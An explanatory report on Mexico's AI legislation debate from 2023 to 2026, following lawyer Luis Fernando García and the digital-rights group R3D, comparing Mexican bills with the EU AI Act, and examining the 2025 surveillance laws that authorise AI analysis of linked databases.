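# Luis Fernando García and R3D on artificial intelligence legislation in Mexico, 2023 to 2026

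## García, R3D and the ideas behind the debate

Luis Fernando García is a Mexican lawyer who works on human rights and digital technology. He co-founded the non-governmental organisation R3D, the Red en Defensa de los Derechos Digitales (Network in Defence of Digital Rights), and ran it until 2025. Since 2023 Mexican legislators have presented many bills on artificial intelligence, some modelled on the European Union's AI Act. García and R3D came to that debate after working against state surveillance for about a decade.

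García studied law at the Universidad Iberoamericana in Mexico City and is a master's candidate in international human rights law at Lund University, Sweden, according to his staff page, The Citizen Lab's *Luis Fernando García*. The Citizen Lab, a University of Toronto group that investigates spyware and other digital threats, employs him as a senior researcher. Its notice of 12 June 2026, *Luis Fernando García On State Surveillance in Latin America* (2026), lists the same post. García (2025) announced on the social network Bluesky that he was leaving R3D's executive directorship after 11 years. His term ended on 1 May 2025, so R3D's later documents are not his unless he signed them. Much of R3D's work under him concerned Pegasus, spyware from the Israeli company NSO Group that gives its operator the contents of a phone. In an interview that Aristegui (2024) published as *Entrevista / Luis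 Fernando García*, he said R3D had asked the defence ministry, from 2019 on, whether it had contracts with Comercializadora Antsua, an intermediary in the Pegasus trade. Until 2021 the ministry answered that it had none. García called that a lie, exposed by army documents that the hacker group Guacamaya leaked and by confirmation from the federal audit office that R3D obtained through records requests. That experience would understandably leave a lawyer with little trust in an agency's own account of the systems it runs.

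According to its entry in the charity directory PVAngels, R3D began its privacy work in late 2013, during the debate on a national code of criminal procedure that covered interception of communications, geolocation and access to metadata. It did not incorporate until 24 March 2015, according to a Supreme Court brief that García Muñoz (his full surname) signed as director. *La trayectoria del movimiento #YoSoy132*, a master's thesis by Ortega Barragán (2021), examines R3D as one of three cases in the later course of the 2012 student protest movement.

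In the same brief García described R3D's methods as research, strategic litigation, public advocacy and campaigns. Its research produced the investigations *Gobierno Espía* ("spying government", 2017) and *Ejército Espía* ("spying army"), and when officials withheld records, R3D went to court. It usually files an amparo, a suit asking a federal court for protection against a law or official act that violates constitutional rights. R3D won an amparo for the army's Pegasus contracts, and an appeals court upheld it after four years of litigation, but R3D reported that the ministry still wasn't handing over the contracts. The Supreme Court has recognised, in a 2022 case among others, that R3D has a legitimate interest in challenging rules that deter people from exercising their rights, so it can challenge a statute in its own name. On AI, R3D has so far relied more on research and advocacy, including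 a contribution to the Inter-American Commission on Human Rights on AI and free expression, and SequIA, a repository of public information on the environmental impact of data centres.

### How a federal bill becomes law

The president, any deputy or senator, any state legislature, or citizens numbering 0.13 per cent of the electoral roll may present a federal bill (*iniciativa*). The presiding board of the receiving chamber sends it to one or more committees. A committee then writes a report (*dictamen*), which may approve the bill, rewrite it, merge it with others or reject it. A bill normally needs a report to reach the full chamber for a vote. If it passes, the other chamber repeats the process, and any changes it makes go back to the first chamber. The president then publishes the law in the official gazette or returns it with objections, which two-thirds of each chamber can override.

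A constitutional amendment needs the votes of two-thirds of the members present in each chamber, then approval by a majority of the state legislatures. This stricter requirement applies to the later proposal to give Congress express power over AI.

The number of AI bills is a poor measure of how close Mexico is to a law, because most stop in committee. A legislator can present a bill without a co-sponsor, which takes little effort and earns some press. A committee can report a bill only with a majority, which in effect requires the governing coalition's consent. Chamber rules set deadlines for these reports, but committees often let them pass, and a bill can stay pending until the legislature's term ends. An AI bill may also need several committees to agree, because AI touches justice, science, labour, security and copyright.

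The same procedure can also move very fast. The president may give up to two bills priority at the start of each ordinary session, and the first chamber then has 30 days to vote. Even without priority status, a majority can shorten or skip most of the waiting. *Submission #1* (Duncan, Magambo and colleagues, 2026), a joint filing to the UN human rights office that R3D co-signed, describes how the Mexican government "fast-tracked" a package of surveillance laws through Congress in July 2025, including the Intelligence Law. Congress sometimes holds an "open parliament" (*parlamento abierto*), a round of public hearings and consultations on a draft. Legislators may ignore what they hear there, so its value depends on whether it takes place before the text is settled.

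### Risk-based regulation: the EU AI Act

Risk-based rules classify AI systems by how much harm lawmakers expect them to cause, and set heavier duties for the riskier ones. The best-known example is the European Union's AI Act, in force since 1 August 2024. It mostly classifies uses rather than techniques, so the same image-recognition model can be subject to heavy duties when police use it and almost none when it sorts a photo album.

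| Class | Examples | Consequence | Applies from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prohibited practices | Social scoring; untargeted scraping of faces to build databases; most live facial recognition by police | Ban, with fines of up to €35 million or 7 per cent of worldwide turnover | 2 February 2025 |
| High-risk uses | Hiring, education, essential services, policing, migration, courts | Risk management, data quality, documentation, logs, human oversight, accuracy | 2 December 2027 (originally 2 August 2026) |
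| High-risk products | AI safety components in regulated products such as toys and lifts | The same duties, alongside product-safety checks | 2 August 2028 (originally 2 August 2027) |
| Transparency cases | Chatbots, deepfakes | Disclosure that a machine is talking, or that content is artificial | 2 August 2026 |
| The rest | Spam filters, most video games | No duties specific to the class | n/a |

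In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing the duties for high-risk systems because the technical standards that companies would use to comply were late. In May 2026 negotiators for the Parliament and the Council provisionally agreed on the two later, fixed dates in the table. They also agreed to give generators already on the market a few extra months to add machine-readable marks to their output. The duties for general-purpose models, the large models that underlie many different products, follow a separate schedule and began on 2 August 2025.

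This approach appeals to legislators because it is predictable. A company can look up its product in a list before building it, and regulators can focus on the systems most likely to do damage. The drawback is that someone has to decide in advance which uses are dangerous, and a harmful system placed in a low-risk class escapes most of the duties. The 2026 delay also matters to anyone borrowing the text, because the bans are in force but the high-risk rules, which make up most of the Act, have no enforcement record to learn from.

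### Rights-based regulation: the test and the three aims

A rights-based law starts from the person a system affects. Whoever interferes with a right must justify the interference by meeting a series of tests in a fixed order. The measure must first be lawful, meaning that a published statute authorises it in terms clear enough for people to foresee when it applies. It must pursue a legitimate aim and be suitable, or capable of advancing that aim. It must be necessary, meaning that no less intrusive measure would be equally effective. Last, it must be proportionate, with a gain that outweighs the harm to the right. The inquiry ends if the measure fails any test, so a surveillance tool that no statute authorises is unlawful even if it is useful.

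This test was part of García's working method long before the AI bills. The website Necessary and Proportionate, which hosts civil-society principles that apply the test to communications surveillance, has a profile of him. In his Supreme Court brief on copyright law, he argued that vague rules do harm just by existing, because people hold back from speaking for fear of a penalty. He also wrote that Mexico differs from Europe and even the United States because its constitution and the American Convention on Human Rights set unusually strict limits on restricting expression. He was not writing about AI, but if he is right, a rule on synthetic content that passes in Europe could still fail in a Mexican court.

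R3D set out its fuller programme in a submission to the consultation on the UN's Global Digital Compact, a framework for digital cooperation that member states adopted in September 2024. R3D wrote that data protection should aim to prevent the abuse of surveillance, detect it, and punish or remedy it.

In R3D's scheme, prevention depends mainly on judges. A statute would define exactly which authorities may use surveillance and when, and a federal judge would authorise a measure only if it is "suitable, necessary and proportionate". R3D also wanted an express ban on mass data gathering and a moratorium on the sale, transfer and use of surveillance technology until there are laws in line with human rights.

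To help detect abuse, R3D proposed keeping records of which officials used which tool on whom, and requiring that people under surveillance be notified. A judge could delay the notice to protect an investigation. An independent body would carry out audits, some at random and with access to classified information, and publish its findings. R3D also wanted the supervising judge to have the technical means to check a surveillance measure without the cooperation, or even the knowledge, of the agency carrying it out. This last demand is unusually specific and fits R3D's experience of receiving false denials in response to its records requests.

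Disciplinary proceedings, simple complaint procedures before data protection authorities, and the courts would provide punishment and remedy. But a remedy can achieve little by itself. R3D won its case over the Pegasus contracts after four years of litigation, and the ministry still did not hand over the documents.

In the submission's chapter on AI, R3D argued that regulation must go beyond ethics because companies can treat ethical principles as voluntary. It asked for human rights assessments at each stage of a system's life, from design and training to funding and deployment. R3D wanted developers to disclose the training data, the benchmarks used in evaluation, the business model and the system's final objectives. It also wanted people to be told when an automated system had processed their data, to be able to opt out, and to have an effective remedy.

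Some of this goes further than the European Act. R3D named predictive policing as an example of technology with discriminatory objectives that developers should not build. The Act bans predictions that a person will commit a crime, but only if they are based solely on profiling or personality traits. R3D was more procedural about police AI in general, asking for a moratorium on law-enforcement systems that have had no human rights assessment. This leaves open what should happen to a system after a favourable assessment.

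### One case: police facial recognition

Suppose a city police force wants to run face-matching software on its street cameras. R3D has reported that Mexico City plans to install more than 30,000 new cameras, for a total of 113,814. Police could use these cameras for such a scheme, though the cameras can't identify anyone without the software.

The European Act bans live face matching in public places, except to search for particular victims or missing people, to prevent an imminent threat to life or a terrorist attack, or to find suspects in listed serious crimes. Police may match faces in recorded footage if they meet the Act's duties for high-risk uses. The Act does not cover AI used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. A Mexican law that copied this exclusion could leave out the army, which García spent years pursuing over Pegasus, whenever it used AI only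 for those purposes.

Someone starting from rights would first ask whether any law allows police to identify people who are merely walking past, and whether it specifies which force may do so, for which crimes and with whose permission. They would then ask whether the software works well enough to find the people the police want, and whether requesting specific footage would work as well. Even if the answers favour the police, the question remains whether finding a few people justifies scanning every face in the street. R3D's list would add an assessment before purchase, a log of searches, notice to those identified and a way to complain. Its opt-out was written with services in mind and has no obvious use here, since pedestrians cannot decline to be filmed.

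The rights test does not automatically lead to a ban. Duncan and colleagues warn that police could turn facial recognition on protesters and journalists, but they concede that unconstrained mass surveillance "sits in a gray area" of international human rights law. Two judges could weigh the same system differently, and police could use it for years before either ruled, a delay that a flat statutory ban avoids.

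A law can use both methods, as the European AI Act does. When police rely on an exception to the ban on live recognition, the Act still requires necessity and proportionality, a fundamental rights impact assessment, and authorisation from a judge or an independent authority, normally in advance. A Mexican law could do the same, but it would need independent institutions to apply it. In its contribution to the 2026 filing, R3D noted that a December 2024 constitutional amendment had abolished INAI, the autonomous institute responsible for data protection and transparency.

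## 2023 and 2024: the first bills and the European model

Mexican legislators have presented more than 60 bills on AI since 2020, according to Practice Source's *New Artificial Intelligence Legislation in Mexico*. Three of them, from 2023 and 2024, tried to cover AI as a whole. Ignacio Loyola Vera, a deputy from the conservative PAN, based his bill on UNESCO's recommendation on AI ethics. Gustavo Madero Muñoz, a senator in the small Grupo Plural, took bans from the EU's draft AI Act. Ricardo Monreal, then Senate leader of the governing party Morena, took the draft's risk classes. None became law before the legislature's term ended in 2024, as the consultancy Boutique Asuntos Públicos noted in *Ley de Inteligencia Artificial* (2024).

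### Loyola: an ethics council without penalties

Loyola Vera's *Ley para la Regulación Ética de la Inteligencia Artificial y la Robótica*, dated 23 May 2023, proposed a 14-member ethics council. Science bodies would send five members; Congress, business and civil society two each; and the president, the human rights commission and the statistics institute one each. Every public or private body would have to inform the council about its use of AI and follow official technical standards, which the council would help draft.

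The bill expressly banned only the misuse of AI for social manipulation, discrimination or violating the rule of law. The ban applied to government as well as companies, but Loyola did not define misuse. The council would refer breaches to a separate science council for sanctions, though the bill set none. His introduction quotes a UN summary, according to which the UNESCO recommendation prohibits using AI for social scoring and mass surveillance. He put neither prohibition into the bill's articles.

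The reporting duty was the useful part because it would have given Mexico at least a partial register of government AI, which R3D still lacked in 2026. Loyola argued for acting early because it would be "too late" once AI was in general use, according to the Cámara de Diputados' *Boletín No. 4474* (2023). The chamber sent his bill to its science committee.

### Madero: European bans and a copyright office

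Six months later, Madero Muñoz's *Ley que Regula el Uso de la Inteligencia Artificial* followed the European model much more closely. It defined AI as systems that produce content, predictions, recommendations or decisions that influence their surroundings, which is nearly the wording of the EU draft. It also used nearly the same wording as the draft to ban selling systems that harm people through subliminal techniques or that exploit the vulnerabilities of age or disability. Madero Muñoz added bans on discriminatory systems and on altering images, audio, video or data to pass them off as true.

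The bill also banned live biometric identification in public places, with three exceptions: identifying possible victims of crime, finding someone who has committed a crime, and guaranteeing national security. These exceptions are wider than the European ones because they cover any crime and require no prior authorisation. The Act also limits police use of its exceptions to member states that have passed their own laws allowing it.

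Madero's bill put the National Copyright Institute, part of the culture ministry, in charge of supervision. That makes some sense for his rules on disclosing AI-made work and its sources, but little for police cameras. The institute could warn offenders or fine them up to 2,000 of the units Mexican law uses for penalties, a little over 200,000 pesos in 2023. Government bodies counted as developers, and the ban on live identification covered any user, so on paper the bill bound the state, but to enforce it an institute inside one ministry would have had to fine another.

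Madero's bill would have prohibited altering an image to "influence" users, with no exception for parody. The European Act only requires people to label deepfakes, with lighter duties for satire. García's copyright brief objected to vague rules on expression. He was not writing about this bill, but his objection applies most directly to its ban on altered images, which would have been hard to defend by his reasoning.

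### Monreal: three classes and a licence for everything

Monreal's Federal Law Regulating Artificial Intelligence, presented at the end of February 2024, was the closest of the three to the European Act in structure. A law-firm summary by Athié Cervantes, Buerón Valenzuela and colleagues, *Bill to regulate artificial intelligence in Mexico* (2024), calls it "greatly inspired by the EU and Chile proposals". The Federal Telecommunications Institute (IFT) would supervise, with advice from a new National AI Commission. Holland & Knight's *Eyes on Mexico* (2024) describes the commission as a body of five scientists. The bill would ban selling, distributing or using any system that could cause severe physical or psychological harm, or that identifies people biometrically without their consent (Digital Policy Alert, *Introduced Federal Law Regulating Artificial Intelligence including prohibition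 of goods and services*, 2024).

| Provision | EU AI Act | Monreal's bill |
|---|---|---|
| Foreign suppliers | Covered if they supply the EU market or if people use the system's output there | Covered if they offer services in Mexico or people use the output there |
| Definition of AI | Systems that infer from their inputs how to produce outputs such as predictions or decisions | Programs capable of calculation, research or reasoning comparable to the human mind's |
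| Classes | Banned, high-risk, transparency duties, the rest | Unacceptable, high, and low or minimal risk |
| Biometric identification | Ban on most live use by police in public | Ban on systems that identify people without consent |
| Entry to the market | No general licence; suppliers of high-risk systems check compliance, often themselves | IFT authorisation before anyone offers a system, even free of charge |
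| Highest fine | €35 million or 7 per cent of worldwide turnover | 10 per cent of annual income |

Monreal's bill took its reach, risk classes and turnover-based fines from the European model. It added a licence requirement, which undercuts the risk classes because even a spam filter would need permission. Its definition of AI widens the problem, since ordinary software also performs calculations and the IFT could have faced licence requests for spreadsheets. That definition is closer to the dictionary definition Loyola used than to the European one, although Legal 500's *Mexico Artificial Intelligence* (2024), which dates the filing to 2 April, calls it very similar to the European one.

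It is less clear how far the bill would have bound government. Athié Cervantes and colleagues describe duties on whoever offers a system in Mexico. The ban on use is wider, and if it applied to police, it would have stopped face matching in the street more completely than the European Act does, because pedestrians have not consented. Legal 500 reports that Congress did not discuss the bill because of the presidential election.

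### The institutions behind the text

The European Act depends on institutions outside it. National supervisors must act independently, data protection authorities oversee much of the police use of biometrics, and people can take an agency to court. Monreal took this into account. In early 2024 the IFT was autonomous under the constitution, and INAI, the data protection institute, was still operating. Madero's bill applied the data protection laws where it had no rule of its own, and let the parties challenge the copyright institute's decisions in court.

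The data protection part was already weak. Luis Ricardo Sánchez Hernández, INAI's director of regulation, told a forum that AI made a reform of the data protection law indispensable, Vocero reported. The decree of 20 December 2024 then abolished both supervisors, INAI and the IFT, along with five other autonomous bodies, according to El Reportero de la Comunidad (2024). A 2025 law, summarised by Baker McKenzie, replaced the IFT with a new telecommunications commission. Anyone reviving Monreal's text would have to choose a new regulator, and changing the name in the article would not restore the old regulator's autonomy.

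R3D draws a similar conclusion about institutions, though it does not apply it to these bills, in *Comentarios al cuestionario del impacto de la IA en los DDHH*, written around March 2026 for the Inter-American Commission's special rapporteur on freedom of expression. R3D discusses the loss of the transparency system and the popular election of judges, and writes that candidates promoted by the government now hold the seats on the Supreme Court. It expects that no independent body will review rights violations caused by AI and that the courts will not offer the necessary guarantees. If R3D is right about the courts, even a law that faithfully copied the European Act would work differently in Mexico.

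### The consultations

While the bills waited in committee, the Senate consulted on what a Mexican AI policy should contain. In April 2023, the Senate and civil society groups set up the Alianza Nacional de Inteligencia Artificial (ANIA), a working group supported by UNESCO and the OECD. That August, the Senate held a forum on regulatory models. Gabriela Ramos, a senior UN official, told the forum that the debate was social rather than technological, Vocero reported in *Analizan en el Senado modelo para regular Inteligencia Artificial* (2023).

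In May 2024 Senator Alejandra Lagunes presented a proposed national AI agenda for 2024 to 2030, which included a National Digital Agency and an ethics committee. In July UNESCO and ANIA presented an assessment of how ready Mexico was for AI. Boutique Asuntos Públicos summarises its recommendations as a specific legal framework, a national strategy and flexible rules. In August, in *Hacia una política de inteligencia artificial centrada en los derechos humanos*, Ricaurte, Cortés and colleagues (2024) proposed putting human rights at the centre of AI policy. They wrote for two groups of Mexican experts, including people the government had nominated to an international AI partnership.

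The regional review *Desafíos regulatorios de la IA en Latam* (2025) still described Mexico as having many isolated bills and no consistent strategy. Congress's power to legislate on AI was also in some doubt. Loyola relied on Congress's power over information technology and Madero on a general clause, and in May 2024 a deputy proposed giving Congress express power over AI, according to Cámara de Diputados (2024). Another bill for a national AI law followed in December 2024 and included a National Artificial Intelligence Center, according to Morrison Foerster.

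R3D's complaint about participation concerns the executive and the 2025 security laws, not ANIA. R3D says the government usually decides without civil society, then presents a finished project at the president's morning press conferences. A forum held before the text is settled is better than that, but it has little effect if the committee that has the bill never considers it.

### For and against copying Europe

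García is not known to have commented on the Loyola, Madero or Monreal bills, and R3D's *Comentarios* do not name the bills or criticise the European model. The clearest regional objection to that model comes from three other organisations, two of them Argentine. In a submission on counter-terrorism to a UN rapporteur, CELS, Derechos Digitales and Fundación Vía Libre (2025) warned that copying Europe's rules would open the way for remote biometric identification in Latin America. They also wanted a ban on predictive AI in counter-terrorism.

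That could happen under Madero's bill. Mexican authorities may do only what the law permits, so an agency could cite an exception to a ban as its permission. A careful judge should reject this, because a phrase exempting "national security" does not specify which agency may act, when, or on whose order. But the bill would still give the agency a statute to cite, which it previously lacked.

Supporters reply, with good reason, that the alternative is no law at all. R3D itself wrote that Mexico has no general or specific regulation of AI, only statutes that let particular authorities use it, so even European rules with loopholes would add something. Ridaura Martínez, in *Facial recognition to preserve security*, argues that the European Act can offer a more protective framework for biometric identification. Vidal Correa, in *Regulation of Artificial Intelligence*, sees Mexico as a hybrid of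 European rigour, social justice and technological sovereignty. Boutique Asuntos Públicos also recommends risk classes with clear prohibitions, as long as they don't impede innovation.

The drafters mostly argued for having a law soon. Madero wrote that no legislation should discourage technology, and that his bill sought a balance between privacy, intellectual property and responsible use. Monreal, while still a senator, called AI one of several challenges that had "already reached us", Vocero reported. By February 2026 he led Morena's deputies and was still saying, in a video made with AI, that the time to legislate had come (Cámara de Diputados, 2026). These arguments would support almost any bill, and neither man explained why Europe's exceptions would be safe with Mexico's security agencies.

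### A watchlist at the bus station

A federal intelligence agency might match faces live at a bus station against a watchlist that includes people organising a protest. Madero's bill is the one to test against this hypothetical case because its text contains a national security exception. R3D has not published this analysis.

The agency would say it is guaranteeing national security. The bill does not define that term, so the agency's own description would initially decide the matter. A passenger would not find out about the scheme, because Madero required notice only to "users" of a system, and here the user is the agency. If she did learn of it, she could petition the copyright institute, which acts only at the request of someone with an interest, but she would have to provide facts and supporting evidence. According to R3D, authorities have already classified the purposes and limits of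 their AI systems on national security grounds, so that evidence is likely to be secret.

If she won anyway, the institute could warn or fine the agency, but the bill gave it no express power to order the cameras turned off.

The European Act also exempts national security, because the EU's treaties reserve it to the member states and the Act could not easily have covered it. National law and the European Convention on Human Rights still apply. Mexico does not have the same reason for an exemption, since its federal Congress makes national security law itself. If Congress exempts the intelligence agencies from an AI law, no other legislature can regulate their use of AI, so the exemption is a policy choice that the drafters should have to defend.

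An agency may have good reason to keep the names on a watchlist secret, since publishing them would warn the people listed, but it can still disclose that the system exists, which law permits it and how often it is wrong. R3D's earlier proposal for an independent auditor with access to classified information would let someone outside the agency see the list without making the names public. The passenger could also still file an amparo, because an AI statute cannot override the constitution, but would again have to know enough to do so.

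### Platform workers: the law that passed

Congress did adopt one set of binding rules on algorithms in this period, as part of a December 2024 reform of the Federal Labour Law for people who work through digital platforms, such as drivers and couriers. R3D called the reform a great advance but said it still had to guarantee data protection and algorithmic transparency. The organisation made the statement in its own name while García was still its director.

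As R3D explains the reform, the rules by which an algorithm assigns work must be transparent, clear and known to the workers. Each platform must write a policy on algorithmic management and make it part of the employment contract. The policy has to explain:

- what follows from obeying or ignoring an instruction
- how customer ratings affect the worker
- which incentives and penalties apply
- whether the platform sorts workers into categories that affect who gets a job.

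Workers must receive it at the start and again whenever it changes. The algorithms must also be reasonable and must not endanger health or discriminate. Article 291-P also requires an appeal process run by a person rather than an automated system.

This is much more concrete than the three general bills. A courier who stops getting jobs after two bad ratings could check whether the policy in her contract provides for that and then raise the matter with a person, without needing a risk classification.

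R3D has reservations about what happens before and after the appeal. It wants impact assessments of the platforms' systems, and periodic evaluations by trained and impartial people. It says workers should get the results, and platforms should modify or suspend any system that threatens or harms workers' rights. R3D also asks for separate assessments of health and safety risks, and for access to dispute resolution, reparation and compensation.

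R3D wants a person to make every decision to suspend a worker or end the relationship. Article 291-P provides for a person to hear the worker's appeal, but by then she may have lost several days' income. The risk in R3D's proposal is that an employee with hundreds of cases a day approves whatever the software recommends. R3D describes this habit, known as automation bias, elsewhere in the *Comentarios*, and it is a good reason to insist on qualified human oversight. The platforms would have to pay for that oversight, and R3D does not estimate the cost.

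Much of R3D's list matches another European law, the EU's directive on platform work, adopted in October 2024. The directive also requires regular evaluations, competent human oversight and a human decision before a platform suspends or terminates an account. R3D does not cite it, but the overlap makes it hard to present R3D as opposed to European models in general. Other Latin American legislatures have also acted on platform work. Derechos Digitales' *Derechos y regulación del trabajo en plataformas en América Latina* (2026) examines laws in Chile, Mexico, Uruguay and Colombia, and treats algorithmic transparency as an emerging right.

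## 2025: AI in the hands of security agencies

In December 2024 Congress required delivery platforms to explain their algorithms to couriers. Seven months later it passed a package of security laws, published on 16 July 2025, that lets police and intelligence agencies analyse personal data with AI and keeps that work secret. Most of the package concerns databases rather than AI, but the databases determine which data the agencies can analyse with AI.

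### The intelligence platform

The Intelligence Law creates the Central Intelligence Platform. El Cronista's *Tu información ya no es privada* describes it as a huge database that will bring together more than 22 public and private registers under the National Intelligence Centre (CNI), the civilian intelligence agency. Pietrasanta (2025), in *Desempaque normativo y principios para la protección de datos en México*, a report for R3D, goes through the law article by article.

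Article 24 lists the records that agencies can access: vehicles and number plates, biometrics, phone data, property, tax, weapons, banking, transport, health and company records. It also covers any other data considered necessary for "intelligence products". Under Article 30, a company must either sign an agreement to connect its database or answer compulsory requests. Authorised agencies, including the National Guard, a police force under army command, can then search the linked records in real time. The law also allows cooperation with foreign governments and companies.

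Article 32, the provision on AI, allows authorities to use AI tools to process and analyse the platform's information and produce those same "intelligence products", according to R3D's *Comentarios*. El Cronista lists the expected results as crime maps, analyses of illegal operations, risk reports and the tracking of criminal structures. Article 32 therefore seems to cover risk reports that could be about one person as well as crime maps that need not name anyone. R3D discusses the article under the heading of predictive systems, but this is its own interpretation, since the wording it cites covers processing and analysis and does not mention prediction.

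All information about the system is confidential, and anyone who shares it risks a penalty. This is hard to reconcile with earlier Supreme Court rulings. García Muñoz, Gaitán Uribe and colleagues (2025), in *El Estado de la Vigilancia*, note that the Court has treated statistics on surveillance as public and has required a "harm test" before an agency withholds information on national security grounds. The law classifies everything in advance, without that test. A judge who followed the earlier rulings could still order an agency to publish, for example, how many searches it ran.

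The constitution still requires a federal judge to authorise the interception of private communications, but the law does not require a judge's authorisation for access to the platform's data. Pietrasanta recommends adding this requirement.

According to R3D, the law's transitional articles required the platform to start operating in early April 2026. There is no known public confirmation that it did, and the secrecy rule makes this hard for outsiders to check.

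### An identity check that leaves a record

The amended General Population Law makes a biometric identity document compulsory. According to the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a US digital rights group, the document is a version of the CURP, Mexico's population registry code, and holds fingerprints and a photograph. People will need it for every public or private service. The law sets fines of 10,000 to 20,000 penalty units, or roughly 1.1 to 2.3 million pesos at 2025 values.

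A second law, on forced disappearances, creates a Single Identity Platform that collects the information generated each time someone uses the identity document. The Intelligence Law then connects this platform to the intelligence platform. If a woman registers at a clinic, opens a bank account and buys a phone line, each check adds an entry, and an analyst could see what she did that week without contacting the clinic, the bank or the phone company. The record's completeness will depend on how many businesses ask for the document. Pietrasanta assumes that everyday activities in general will require it.

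Phone companies must also link every line to its owner's biometric identity and cut off anyone who refuses. In April 2022 the Supreme Court struck down a similar measure, a national register of mobile phone users that would have included biometric data. The Court accepted that fighting crime was a legitimate aim and that the register would help to some extent. But it found less intrusive options, such as judicial authorisation, time limits on storage and less sensitive data, so the register failed the proportionality test. It also held that consent means little when people who withhold it lose their phone service. The 2025 register has much the same weakness, though a Court with different members would now hear the case.

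### The navy law

On 7 November 2025, the government published a new organic law for the navy. R3D quotes three of its articles. Article 2 lets the navy take part in cyberdefence and cybersecurity and use AI as a technological tool. Article 5 creates Strategic Support Units for Cyberdefence and Artificial Intelligence. Article 37 gives these units the job of applying AI as an "analytical tool" to operations in cyberspace, the electromagnetic spectrum and space, and to "information operations", in support of naval operations.

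Information operations can mean protecting the navy's communications, but in military usage the term also covers influencing what other people believe. R3D emphasises the articles' references to AI but does not discuss the term "information operations". It worries mainly that military agencies gained AI powers just after Congress created the linked databases.

### The government's case

The government presents the platform as a tool for solving crimes. According to *Reformas en Materia de Seguridad* (2025), a set of slides dated 24 June, the law should help security institutions prevent crime and support investigations led by prosecutors, to obtain convictions and reduce impunity. The lower house's security committee described the law as part of a strategy to fight criminal groups through prevention and intelligence work while guaranteeing fundamental rights (Cámara de Diputados, 2025). Morena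 and its allies defended the telecommunications law in the package as a way to fight extortion and kidnapping, according to El Cronista's *El gobierno te espía*.

The argument about disappearances is serious because Mexico's official register lists more than 100,000 missing people, and a family may spend years searching hospitals and morgues. If a missing man's identity document turned up in a clinic's records, a search team could learn within minutes that he was alive and where he was. But that search starts with a named person whose family wants him found, and it doesn't require intelligence agencies to have standing access to everyone else's records. This is why Pietrasanta says the powers go beyond their purpose.

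Critics called the package mass surveillance, and some of the replies were weak. In the Senate, Francisco Ramírez Acuña of the PAN described the law as "espionage disguised as public policy", Mexico News Daily (2025) reported. Félix Salgado Macedonio of Morena suggested that opposition senators were worried about their accounts in tax havens. According to the slides, the platform's staff will be certified and trained in honesty, public service and love of country. That may improve recruitment, but it doesn't help outsiders find out when someone has abused the system.

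Mexico's poor record on controls weakens what would be a better defence, that the records already exist and analysts will look up only suspects. R3D's *Decreto por el que se reforman, derogan y adicionan diversas disposiciones*, a draft bill, gives an example from 2018. Federal organised-crime prosecutors bought 255,500 searches of phone locations, to be used within nine months. The federal prosecutor's office reported making 207 real-time location requests that year. R3D concludes that the office either spied illegally on a massive scale or wasted a great deal of public money. The figures are not enough to determine which, but they show how little the official reporting reveals about actual use.

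### What García and R3D said about the package

Few comments by García on the package are on record. El Cronista quotes him on military espionage and the lack of real judicial control. *Reforma de seguridad, vigilancia masiva de la población* (Cerdeira, 2025) summarises a February 2025 radio interview in which R3D's director called the reform essentially a mass surveillance law and the consolidation of a police state. The summary does not name the director, but García held the post until May. He is not known to have spoken about the package at a congressional hearing.

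*El Estado de la Vigilancia*, published in January 2025 before Congress took up the laws, shows the standard García would apply to them. García, who is listed as first author, and his four co-authors accept that intelligence work can serve legitimate ends and help investigate crime. They add, following the Inter-American Court of Human Rights, that controls on it must be especially strict because it takes place in secret.

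R3D's draft bill builds on that report. It criticises an emergency procedure that lets prosecutors get phone data first and ask a judge to ratify the request within 48 hours. R3D says this exception has become the usual practice and that some requests never reach a judge. It therefore wants a federal judge to review every form of surveillance, beforehand or immediately afterwards.

R3D links on its website to the joint statement of 26 June 2025 about the package, but the copy in Data Cívica's *Organizaciones rechazamos el paquete legislativo que avanza para legalizar la vigilancia* (2025) does not include R3D among its 13 signatories. The signatories objected most strongly to the military provisions. The defence ministry could now process information for intelligence on grounds of national security, and the National Guard no longer needed a judge's authorisation for stored phone data or live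 location. They also pointed out that the laws let the Guard run undercover operations, a power the Supreme Court had struck down in 2023.

The statement does not mention AI. R3D made the connection to AI later, in the *Comentarios*, where it argued that biometric and personal data are being concentrated in databases that authorities will process with predictive tools. The statutes provide for this concentration, but R3D is inferring that authorities will use predictive tools, which is reasonable given Article 32 and other agencies' announcements.

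Pietrasanta's recommendations are more specific. R3D wants Congress to repeal the surveillance provisions or put them under strict judicial control, ban compulsory links between databases that lack such control, limit how long agencies keep data, and regulate algorithms used in decisions that affect people. Pietrasanta also cites a 2023 judgment against Colombia, in which the Inter-American Court required intelligence laws to specify the types of personal data that agencies may keep. Article 24 will be hard to defend against that requirement because its last item covers any data considered necessary.

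R3D has filed amparo suits against the package. A victory might help only R3D, because the 2024 judicial reform limited the courts' power to make rulings against statutes apply to everyone.

### What is known about government AI

R3D's *Comentarios* also list uses of AI in government. R3D says at least 14 federal bodies use AI or are developing it in-house, for surveillance and intelligence, public services, tax and detecting irregularities. The evidence for the items on this list is uneven.

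| Use | What R3D relies on | What remains uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| AI analysis of linked databases; navy AI units | Published laws | Whether any agency has used these powers |
| At least 14 bodies using or developing AI | Apparently a WIRED report of March 2026, the nearest citation | Which bodies they are, as R3D gives no list |
| Predictive models for the Financial Intelligence Unit | Press report of an official announcement, November 2025 | Whether the models are in use |
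| Risk classes for taxpayers | The tax authority's 2024 plan; press reports on its 2026 extension | How often the classification is wrong |
| Algorithms for social programmes | The anti-corruption secretariat's reply to a records request | Nearly everything, as the project is still in development |
| Military database of profiled people | Army documents leaked by Guacamaya | Whether the army has added AI, which the documents only plan |

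The taxpayer system is the best documented. The tax authority's 2024 plan described machine learning that would classify risky taxpayers, find tax evasion networks and spot inconsistent invoices linked to smuggling and shell companies. According to press reports that R3D cites, the authority extended the analysis for 2026 to digital payment services such as PayPal and Mercado Pago. It would flag frequent cash deposits, income from catalogue sales, undocumented loans between relatives, and card spending that doesn't match declared income.

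Many honest people do these things. A woman who sells cosmetics from a catalogue and lends money to her brother could trigger two of the flags. R3D says nobody knows whether the system has a procedure for complaints and corrections. The organization identifies a risk that taxpayers will be wrongly classified, but it cites no case of this happening.

Mexican law may give the catalogue seller a way to challenge her classification. Pietrasanta describes a right to object to automated processing that evaluates a person's economic situation or reliability without human involvement and significantly affects that person. The right appears in the data protection law for public bodies, and a 2025 law extended it to companies. But she would first have to know that the authority had classified her, and then justify her objection.

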